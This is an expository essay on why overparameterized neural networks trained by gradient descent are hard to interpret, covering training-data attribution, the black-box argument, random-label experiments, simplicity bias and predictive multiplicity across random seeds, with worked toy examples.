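# Why overparameterized models trained by gradient descent are hard to interpret, and how far data attribution explains their predictions

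## Overparameterized models, gradient descent and three ways to explain a prediction

Machine learning gets a computer to make predictions by giving it examples instead of rules written by a person. It produces a model, which is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as the name of the animal in it. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a modern model, the parameters may outnumber the available data points by several orders of magnitude, as Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026) note in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*. Models of this size often predict well on inputs they were not trained on. It is much harder to explain why one of them gave a particular answer, and the research field of interpretability studies this problem. One of its approaches explains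 a prediction by identifying the training examples behind it.

### Training, one step at a time

In supervised learning, a common form of machine learning, each training example pairs an input with its correct answer, such as a picture of an animal with the animal's name. The model is usually a neural network, which Stein and Raidl (2026) describe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* as a layered graph of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. The designers choose the arrangement of neurons before training. Training changes the weights, which make up nearly all the parameters.

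The loss measures how far a model's prediction is from the correct answer, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small. Developers then check the model on separate test data, because a low training loss doesn't guarantee good answers on other data. The query is the input whose prediction someone wants to explain. For a language model, it is often an input together with the output.

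The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way. For a single parameter $w$ and loss $L$, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{dL}{dw},$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

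Gradient descent can fit the model $f(x) = wx$ to one training example with input 2 and correct answer 6. The loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, and its slope with respect to $w$ is $(wx - y)x$. If $w$ starts at 1, the model predicts 2, so the error is −4, the loss is 8 and the slope is −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update gives $w = 1 - 0.1 \times (-8) = 1.8$. The prediction is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 2.88. A second step takes $w$ to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the prediction is 6 and the slope is zero. With a learning rate of 0.6, the first step would overshoot to 5.8, which is further from 3 than the starting point, and each later step would move $w$ further away.

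For the query $x = 5$, the model predicted 5 before the first step and predicts 9 after it, although no training example had the input 5. The example at 2 changed the prediction at 5 because both predictions depend on the same $w$. Any attempt to trace a prediction to training data relies on the fact that training examples affect predictions only through the parameters.

Training a real network uses the same step, but the gradient has millions or billions of entries. The backpropagation algorithm computes them all by applying the chain rule backwards through the network. *From Horner's rule to neural networks* (Pareschi, 2026) works through the same calculation for an ordinary polynomial. In practice, each step averages the gradient over a small random batch of examples. Unlike in the toy model, the slope for any one weight depends on the current values of the other weights, as Stein and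 Raidl stress, so the history of a single weight makes little sense on its own.

### More coefficients than points

Add a second training example to the toy problem, with input 1 and answer 4. The model $f(x) = wx$ can no longer satisfy both, since one example requires $w = 3$ and the other $w = 4$. The best compromise in squared error is 3.2, which gives 16 at the query $x = 5$. If the model also has a constant term, exactly one straight line, $2 + 2x$, passes through both points, and the answer at 5 is 12. Allow a squared term as well and the data stop deciding. Every curve of the form

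$$2 + 2x + c(x-1)(x-2)$$

passes through both points, whatever the number $c$, because the last term vanishes at 1 and at 2. At $x = 5$ the curve gives $12 + 12c$. That is 12 if $c$ is 0, 24 if $c$ is 1, and 0 if $c$ is −1, all with zero training loss.

Pareschi treats these cases (fewer coefficients than data points, equally many, more) as regimes of one matrix equation, and points out that overparameterization already appears in linear algebra, "as the loss of uniqueness". A model is overparameterized when it has enough adjustable numbers that many different settings fit its training data equally well. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, or almost exactly. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) makes the idea of overparameterization more precise by counting equations. With $N$ training examples and $q$ output numbers for each,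 an exact fit has to satisfy $qN$ equations. If the number of parameters $D$ exceeds $qN$, then for almost every training set the exact fits, where any exist, form a surface of dimension $D - qN$. The curve above has three coefficients and must pass through two points, which leaves one free dimension, the number $c$.

Counting equations and parameters does not settle every case. Steerling-8B, a language model from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), has about 8 billion parameters and processed 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its main training run. Its equations far outnumber its parameters, so we should not expect an exact fit. Yet *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), explains that deep networks in general have many equally good settings, partly because of symmetries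 among their weights. For example, exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes no predictions, so this symmetry is harmless. Settings cause trouble when they agree on the training data but differ on the query, as the curves do.

For the curve, the exact fit that training reaches depends on the starting point. If all three coefficients start at zero and the steps are small enough, gradient descent ends at $c = 1/7$, and the curve predicts about 13.7 at $x = 5$. If the coefficient of the squared term starts at 1 instead, the same procedure on the same two examples ends at $c = 3/14$, and the curve predicts about 14.6. Further training does not remove the difference, because the loss is flat along the direction in which the two fits differ.

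Developers can also build in a preference for simple solutions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits a polynomial of order 150 and penalizes higher powers more heavily. When the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, and the penalty selects the line. The same polynomial can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson concludes that the success of overparameterized models is no great mystery, provided they combine flexibility with a preference for simple solutions.

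The preference has to suit the problem, though. Wein and Wojtowytsch studied polynomials with far more coefficients than data points and compared rules for choosing among the exact fits. One common rule keeps the squared coefficients small in a standard basis (the Chebyshev polynomials). Under this rule, as the degree grows, the curve approaches zero over most of the interval while passing through every data point. Another rule keeps the curve close to the true function, but they prove this only for a restricted class of functions. They also describe how a large network can reach a bad exact fit. If it is trained on the original data together with many extra examples that have meaningless answers, it fits the original data perfectly and may produce noise elsewhere.

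So a prediction depends on the starting point, the form of the model and any built-in preference, as well as on the training examples. This makes it harder to explain the prediction by its data.

### One wrong answer and three explanations

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) examines a photograph of a ballpoint pen that a ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, classified as a keyboard. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. An explanation of this prediction can focus on the photograph, the network or the training data.

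*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes feature attribution as giving each feature of the input a score for its effect on the output. An early method, occlusion, covers parts of an image with grey squares and records how the prediction changes. If the score for "keyboard" collapsed when a square hid something in the background of the photograph, that part of the background probably misled the network. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) gives a real example of this kind. A network mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and the explanation method picked out the phrase "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show the bird in a wetland. The explanation starts from the query, but one has to look at the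 training data to make sense of it.

Component attribution identifies which internal parts of the network computed the answer. Shah and colleagues divided the ResNet-50 into 22,720 filters, small pattern detectors that together perform most of its computation. They switched off a random 5 percent of the filters 100,000 times, each time recording the margin by which the network scored the correct class above its closest competitor. They then fitted a linear regression to the results, which gave each filter a score for that photograph. Switching off three filters chosen by these scores changed the answer from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen" and left the network's average margin on other images unchanged.

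The repair is impressive, but it explains less than it seems to. Over many test images, the effects that the scores predicted for this network correlated at 0.65 with those that Shah and colleagues measured, so adding up separate contributions is only an approximation. They also caution that setting a filter to zero does not cleanly remove it, because the rest of the network then receives signals unlike those of normal operation. Identifying three filters also does not show what they detect.

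Training data attribution is the study of which training examples led to a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017) posed this question for modern networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They proposed tracing a prediction back through the learning algorithm to the training data, "where the model parameters ultimately derive from". Earlier work, they observed, had taken the trained model as given and used it to explain predictions, which left open where the model came from. Koh and Liang instead considered how a prediction would have changed if a certain training example had been missing or slightly different. In the toy problem with a single coefficient, deleting the example at 1 changes the prediction at $x = 5$ from 16 to 15.

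Statisticians had been asking this question about small regressions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang mention an experiment from 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Answering it exactly for the pen would mean retraining the network about 1.28 million times, leaving out a different photograph each time, so Koh and Liang used a formula from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining.

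Mucsányi and colleagues put the reasoning into one line. If $X$ is the query, $\theta$ the parameters and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the training examples, then the prediction is

$$Y = \text{Model}(X;\, \theta(z_1, \dots, z_n)).$$

An explanation in terms of $X$ alone leaves out everything inside the inner brackets. A bizarre answer may come from defective training examples even when the query is ordinary. One could trace the answer back only as far as the parameters, but these are millions of raw numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Training examples are pictures or texts that a person can look at, and a developer who finds a bad one can relabel it, remove it or add better ones. The practical case for attributing predictions to training examples is strong, and I think it is stronger than the theoretical one, because predictions also depend on the starting point and the form of the model.

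Separate research communities study the three kinds of explanation, but Zhang and colleagues show that all three rely on the same few techniques, above all changing something and recording what happens to the output. Occlusion changes the photograph, switching off filters changes the trained network, and leaving out a training example changes how the network is trained.

Each kind of explanation also misses something that another can partly supply. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give the example of a zebra. Feature attribution may highlight the stripes without showing whether the network learned them from zebras or from some unrelated pattern, while data attribution may pick out a training photograph without showing which part of it mattered. They address this by scoring regions within the training images. In one test, using a training photograph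 of a person and a dog, the method highlighted the person when the query image showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog.

Some developers now try to provide all three explanations from the start. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B so that a user can relate any group of generated tokens to parts of the input, to human-readable concepts inside the model and to training data. For the link to training data, they describe retrieving similar text. Similarity is a weaker relation than the one Koh and Liang studied, since a passage can resemble an output without having changed it.

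A researcher with access to the system can look at every pixel, every filter and every training photograph. Why is it still so hard to say what made the network classify the pen as a "keyboard"? And if someone found the training photographs without which the network would have answered "ballpoint pen", how much of the error would that explain?

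## The argument that a highly expressive model is a black box

A common answer is that the network is a black box: people can see what goes in and what comes out, but nothing in between tells them why. In the case of the pen, this cannot mean that the workings were hidden, because the researchers could read and alter every weight. The argument usually starts instead from expressiveness, the range of functions that a model can represent. In steps, it goes like this:

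1. The architecture (the arrangement of neurons) barely restricts which function the network learns.
2. The training data, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights, such as gradient descent) and chance therefore determine the function.
3. Nobody knows a description of that function much shorter than the list of its weights.
4. A person cannot grasp a description that long.

Therefore, full access to the weights does not give anyone an understanding of the model.

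Experiments from 2016 support the first step of the argument, and two essays from 2019 and 2020 on networks and brains supply most of the rest. The conclusion is roughly right, but every step needs some correction, and the corrections change what the conclusion covers.

### Secrecy, prediction opacity and learning opacity

The black-box argument is that a highly expressive model can be hard to understand even if the company that built it publishes the weights. Stein and Raidl divide this difficulty into prediction opacity, which means not knowing what in a trained model accounts for its outputs, and learning opacity, which means not understanding how training produced the model. Even engineers who wrote the training code and recorded every update can face both.

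Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of training, one of which is sensitivity to the initial weights. Developers draw these weights at random from a distribution they choose. In a 2010 experiment, two distributions of the same type with different settings led to test errors that differed by up to 12 percent. In a 2015 experiment, a network trained successfully with initial weights from one distribution but failed to train at all with weights from another.

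Another property is feedback, since the update to each weight depends on all the others. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to find a usable theory of how the weights of a realistic network change during training. Researchers instead run experiments and generalize from the results, with the usual risks of statistical inference.

Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In an early study of curriculum learning, which presents easy examples first, a network was trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes. Its accuracy on new pictures depended on when it switched to the varied shapes. Stein and Raidl also cite Koh and Liang, who flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 test images by changing a single training image too slightly for a person to see.

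Unlike a meteorologist, who has to work from imprecise measurements of the atmosphere, a developer has an exact description of the training process, the program itself, and can run it again. But the developer usually cannot foresee the effect of different initial weights or different data without running it. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a network without these properties would learn in a fundamentally different way. Their evidence on initial weights is less direct than the rest because it compares distributions rather than individual random draws, and they concede that the verdict depends on what one counts as a small change.

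### Networks that fit random labels

The best-known evidence that architecture barely restricts learning comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the labels of its 50,000 training pictures with random ones, so a frog might be labeled "truck". Nothing in the pictures predicted the new labels, so a network could only memorize them. They did the same with ImageNet and trained standard networks on both collections without adjusting the training settings to the new task.

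| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Multilayer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Multilayer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

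Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 percent on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing useful for new pictures. They still memorized all of the CIFAR-10 labels and most of the roughly one million ImageNet labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks could even fit labels when pure noise replaced the photographs. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and their accuracy on new pictures declined steadily as the share of random labels grew.

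Zhang and colleagues also prove that memorization takes surprisingly few weights. For any $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each, and any list of target values, a network of the form

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\, 0)$$

can match the whole list. The weights $a$ turn each input into a single number, and a suitable choice of $a$ makes all $n$ numbers different. Arrange the examples in increasing order of these numbers, and place each threshold $b_j$ just below the number for example $j$. Neuron $j$ then outputs zero for all earlier examples. So one can choose $w_1$ to get the first example right, then choose $w_2$ to get the second right without disturbing the first, and continue to the end of the list. The total is $2n + d$ weights. For the CIFAR-10 training pictures, which the researchers cropped to 2,352 numbers each, it comes to 102,352. The small Inception network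 had 1,649,402.

Architecture hardly limits which training labels a large network can fit, but it can still greatly affect what the network does on other inputs. The multilayer perceptron in the table, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, has 1,735,178 parameters, slightly more than the small Inception network. Both networks classify every training picture correctly when trained on the true labels, but on new pictures the perceptron is right 52 percent of the time and the Inception network 86 percent. The training pictures were the same, so most of this gap presumably comes from the architecture.

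Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, treat the architecture as setting a prior, a probability for each function before any data arrive. For simple yes-or-no functions, they combined this prior with a measure of how well each function fits the data. The result accurately predicted what networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) would learn. The second step of the argument therefore omits the architecture, which helps to determine the function along with the data, the optimizer and chance.

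The optimizer may matter less than the argument implies. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew sets of weights at random until they found one with a low training loss. These networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. Wilson's explanation is that, among the sets of weights that fit the training data, those that also predict well vastly outnumber the others. Chance still affects individual predictions, since equally accurate networks can disagree about them.

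### A preference for simple solutions

A model that can fit anything can still learn something simple. Wilson's polynomial of order 150 learns simple curves because of a penalty added on purpose. In linear models, gradient descent favors simple fits without any penalty. If all the weights start at zero, every update adds a multiple of some training input to them, so the final weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. Zhang and colleagues show that only one exact fit has this form, and that it has the smallest sum of squared weights of any exact fit. In the example of curves through two points, gradient descent started from zero and ended at $c = 1/7$, the value that minimizes the sum of the squared coefficients.

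However, small weights do not guarantee good predictions. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model exactly to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2 percent. When they passed the images through a standard filter before fitting, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell to 0.6 percent.

A preference for simple solutions also helps explain double descent. Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, its test error will fall and then rise, because a larger model starts to fit the noise in its data. In many experiments, the error does rise, but it peaks near the size at which the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Near the peak there are few exact fits, and they may all be contorted. A much larger model has many exact fits, and a preference for simple solutions can favor the smoother ones.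 Wilson reproduces the effect in a linear model and traces the first reports of it to 1989.

Researchers disagree about how to describe this preference. Sheppert (2026), in *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, distinguishes nominal capacity, which depends on the number of parameters, from effective capacity, the set of functions that training actually explores. Sheppert holds that effective capacity can be far smaller than nominal capacity in large networks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the same training procedure also memorized the labels in the random-label experiment, so the set of functions it can reach cannot be small. Their objection seems right, and it implies that simplicity must lie in which function training selects on a given dataset.

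Wilson measures the simplicity of a single trained model by how far one can compress it. If $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the model, given its architecture, and $n$ is the number of training examples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\text{expected error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \log 2 + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In practice, researchers use the size of the compressed file in place of $K$. With the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the square root is below 1, and the bound therefore informative, only if $K$ is less than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The weights of the small Inception network take up about 6.6 megabytes at ordinary precision. Yet Wilson cites a bound of this general type showing, with at least 95 percent probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 percent on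 CIFAR-10. Wilson adds that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than small ones do.

Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this explains why networks predict well. A description that is short in one language can be long in another. Bounds like Wilson's are therefore tight only when the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the problem. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to good predictions without such an assumption.

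Who is right hardly matters to the black-box argument. If trained networks compress well, descriptions much shorter than the weights exist, and the third step is false as stated. But a compressed file is no easier to read than the weights, because compression removes repetition, which often helps a reader. The third step should be that nobody knows a description of the function in terms a person can follow.

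### Short code, long results

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make the best case for this version of the argument. A programmer can write fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students can learn what those lines do. After training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who can say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

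Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to the world that the network has to deal with. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules is unbeatable. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and a player who knows a few rules still has much to learn. Recognizing objects also draws on many facts that no general principle yields, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network has to learn these details from its data and store them in its weights. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet to fewer than about 100,000 free parameters, and that the compressed networks were no easier to understand.

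They recommend understanding networks through the architecture, learning rule, objective (what training tries to minimize) and data that produced them. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, go further and call neural networks "glass boxes", since their makers specify the whole procedure and can inspect each weight. They argue that people call networks black boxes because they expect to find readable rules inside, and that there may be none. They think networks and brains work by "direct fit", adjusting a great many parameters to a great many examples and then handling new cases by their closeness to old ones.

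Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve, all with inputs between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range as accurately as the true formula, which needs one parameter, but it failed outside the range. They then trained the same kind of network on 30,000 points from a wider range, in which the curve gave way to a random path, and the network fitted that too. They argue that if someone had found something like a sine wave inside the first network, it would have been there because the data had that shape, not because the network had learned a rule it could apply elsewhere.

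The example only partly supports their view. A network does not need a general rule to fit one curve on one interval, but networks trained on more varied problems may still learn one. Hasson and colleagues compare training to evolution, which has a short theory and complicated products. The comparison is good, but it also shows the limits of this kind of understanding, since a biologist who knows how natural selection works still has to dissect an animal to learn how its kidneys work.

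Explaining networks by their training can work well for general skills. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) draws on an experiment in which newborn chicks grew up in chambers where they saw a single object from a limited range of angles. The researchers rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and trained networks on 10,000 images from each rearing condition. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognize the object from new angles. Networks that learned from the order of the images in time also succeeded and failed at much the same angles as the chicks. The visual environment and the learning rule explain a good deal about this ability. A related study, *Computational origins of shape perception*, found that the smallest network tested largely failed to learn shape perception, while larger ones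 succeeded, so making the network small enough to interpret would have removed the ability.

The same kind of explanation does not show why the network mistook a pen for a keyboard. Its architecture, learning rule and objective were the same for that photograph as for every one it classified correctly, so on their own they cannot account for the difference. The training data might, but Lillicrap and Kording point out that nobody could take in all of a large training set. An explanation would have to identify the part of the data that mattered for this photograph. Learning opacity makes that difficult, because someone who understands a single update still cannot foresee the combined effect of many thousands.

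### How much a person has to grasp

The last step of the argument treats length as the obstacle. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a model is to understand. Take a linear model with a million inputs and a million coefficients, whose prediction is

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{1{,}000{,}000}\, x_{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Each term adds an amount that does not depend on the other terms. For any query, one can sort the terms by size, read the ten largest and calculate exactly how much the rest contribute. This shows how the model arrived at its answer without requiring anyone to understand all million coefficients. If the data did not determine the coefficients, it is less clear what can be learned from them about the world.

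A very short program can be harder to follow. Stein and Raidl discuss the logistic map, which biologists use to model populations. One version replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$ and repeats. After ten steps, it reaches about 0.530 if it starts from 0.51 and about 0.996 if it starts from 0.52. Anyone can check each step, but the rule doesn't show why the two results are so far apart.

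A single parameter can even hold an unlimited amount of information. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which differ only in the number $\alpha$. For suitable sets of inputs, however large, choosing $\alpha$ can produce any pattern of positive and negative values at those inputs. The digits of one number can therefore encode a thousand yes-or-no labels.

Deep networks are hard to follow mainly because their parts interact. The effect of one weight depends on the weights before and after it, so the weights don't make separate contributions that could be ranked. Shah and colleagues predicted the effects of switching off filters by adding up a score for each one, and their predictions were only approximately right. A modest-sized network with strong interactions could well be harder to understand than a linear model with a million coefficients.

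People also understand many things that are too long to hold in mind. Nobody knows a whole encyclopedia, but a reader can find the article on balloons and check it. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about the details of the world is a good reason to expect that any complete account of an image-recognition network will be long, but a much weaker reason to think that the account could not be divided into readable parts. Whether real networks divide this way is a question for research on circuits (subsets of a network's components said to carry out one behaviour) and on superposition (the storing of more features than a layer has neurons).

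Lillicrap and Kording write that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. If this is impossible, they suggest looking for a proof. But they set a very high standard for success, since they say a useful description would let a programmer write a powerful network without training it. A mechanic can find out why an engine stalled without being able to design one, and someone who asks about the pen wants that kind of explanation.

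A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. Nobody yet has a faithful description of the whole function computed by a large trained network in a form that a person can follow, and the weights and training code do not supply one. The main reasons are the interactions among the weights and the amount of detail that the network absorbs from its data. Having many parameters and being able to fit random labels are not enough to cause this difficulty, since a large linear model has both properties. The difficulty concerns the function as a whole, and a single prediction may depend on only a small part of the network or the training data. The random-label experiment gives some reason to look at the data, because changing only the labels, with the same pictures and network design, reduced accuracy on new pictures from 86 percent to chance.

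## Equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases

Suppose someone trained the ResNet-50 that mistook a pen for a keyboard again, using the same code and photographs but a different random seed. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so changing it gives the network different starting weights and usually a different order of training examples. The second network would almost certainly be about as accurate as the first, but it might recognize the pen. If it did, the photograph and the training data would not fully explain the first network's error, because the seed also contributed.

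### Two weights and one training example

A model with two weights is enough to produce this effect. It predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its only training example has the input $(1, 2)$ and the correct answer 5. All weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit the example exactly. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

$$(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1, 2).$$

The first bracket is a single number, so every step moves the weights along the direction $(1, 2)$. Here are two runs with a learning rate of 0.1.

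| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| After one step | (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 0) |
| After two steps | (0.75, 1.5) | (2.75, 0.5) |
| Final weights | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Prediction for the training input (1, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction for the query (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |

Both runs start by predicting 0 for the training example, and their losses are identical at every step, so a developer who recorded only the loss could not tell them apart. But after training, one model predicts 1 for the query and the other predicts 3.

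The reason is that the direction $(2, -1)$ is perpendicular to the training input. Moving the weights along it leaves the prediction for the training example unchanged, so the loss has no slope in that direction and training never moves the weights that way. The quantity $2w_1 - w_2$, which measures the position along this direction, therefore keeps its starting value: 0 in the first run and 5 in the second. The query $(1, 0)$ equals one fifth of $(1, 2)$ plus two fifths of $(2, -1)$, so after training the prediction for it is

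$$\tfrac{1}{5} \times 5 + \tfrac{2}{5}\,(2w_1 - w_2) = 1 + \tfrac{2}{5}\,(2w_1 - w_2).$$

The 1 comes from the training example and the rest from the starting weights. Both models predict 10 for the query $(2, 4)$ because it is a multiple of the training input, so the starting weights make no difference. They predict 0 and 5 for the query $(2, -1)$, where only the starting weights matter.

The same holds for linear models of any size. According to *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), the starting point fixes the part of the weights that does not affect predictions on the training data, and gradient descent does not change that part. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that gradient descent therefore ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) adds that gradient descent can reach any exact fit from a suitable starting point.

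### Underspecification, the Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity

Researchers have several names for this situation, and some use them interchangeably, but they pick out different things.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Overparameterization makes this likely, but a small model can have the same problem. One of the paper's examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of an infection $D$. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. A transmission rate of 0.5 with infections lasting 5 days gives the same early growth as a transmission rate of 0.4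 with infections lasting 10 days. Pairs of values that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best. In symbols, if $\mathcal{F}$ contains the models under consideration, $L$ is the loss on a chosen dataset and $L^*$ is the lowest loss that any of them achieves, then

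$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon \}.$$

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four perspectives on a murder never converge on a single truth, as Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Allocation Multiplicity*. They note that nobody can list all the good models in a class as large as neural networks. Researchers therefore sample them, often by retraining with different seeds, so their experiments may miss good models that would disagree even more.

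Predictive multiplicity means that models in the Rashomon set give different predictions for the same input. A large Rashomon set does not guarantee predictive multiplicity, because some of its models may differ only in the order of neurons within a layer, which does not affect their predictions.

The two-weight model shows all three. Suppose each held-out input is a multiple of $(1, 2)$ and its answer is the same multiple of 5. Both trained models then get perfect scores, so the procedure is underspecified. With zero tolerance, the Rashomon set is the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. The two models predict 1 and 3 for the query $(1, 0)$, which is an example of predictive multiplicity.

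Measures of predictive multiplicity can differ widely for the same models. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set disagree. Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two models drawn from the set disagree on an input. If 45 of 50 models call a tumor benign and 5 call it malignant, the case counts in full toward ambiguity, but only 18 percent of the pairs disagree about it. Adding models to the set can raise ambiguity but cannot lower it.

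### What changes with the seed

D'Amour and colleagues made the problem widely known with their experiments. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 16 percent of the test images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, the average was 51 percent.

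These numbers give a lower bound on how often a mistake like the one about the pen depends on the random seed. Two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so on average each is wrong on at least half of the images they disagree on, or 8 percent of the test set. Each is wrong on about 24 percent of the test set overall, so for at least a third of one network's mistakes, a network trained with another seed would typically have given a different answer, though not always the right one.

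In medicine, a prediction on which models disagree may affect a patient's treatment. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied five kinds of medical images with four network architectures. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer with a randomly initialized one and trained the whole network on the medical images. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 models, varying only the new layer's initial weights.

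In the main statistical test by Lockfisch and colleagues, all but two of the 1,000 models were indistinguishable in accuracy from the best model in their group. But the models disagreed about individual images. For 1.2 percent of the blood cell images, at least one of the 50 models with one architecture disagreed with the others. With another architecture, this happened for 50 percent of the breast ultrasounds. The researchers describe such predictions as "ultimately determined by a random seed".

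The 50 percent figure measures ambiguity, and two models drawn from the same group agreed on about 89 percent of the ultrasounds. The dataset was also small, with 546 ultrasounds for training and 156 for testing. With so few test images, the main statistical test could not separate models whose accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points. A second test, which compares models image by image, found more differences, particularly on abdominal scans. "Equally accurate" therefore sometimes means only that the available data cannot show which model is better. However, the blood cell and X-ray models also disagreed, and their accuracies were much closer.

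A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, so disagreement might grow with the number of parameters. To test this, Lockfisch and colleagues trained another 500 models, using a network with 5.3 million parameters and a related one with 19.5 million.

| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of images on which all 50 models agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
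| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |

The larger network's predictions were more stable where it was clearly more accurate, and stability changed little elsewhere. This contradicts earlier work that held that more complex models should disagree more. The comparison shows that parameter count is a poor guide to how arbitrary a prediction is, but it doesn't show what happens when a model first becomes overparameterized, because both networks already had far more parameters than training images. There were also changes for individual patients that the totals don't reflect. Among the chest X-rays, about 5 percent of the images switched between unanimous and contested with the larger network,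 although accuracy hardly changed.

A seed usually controls several random choices at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied the separate effects of the initial weights, the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. On each of five datasets, they trained groups of 100 networks, varying only one of these in some groups and all of them in others. They then kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

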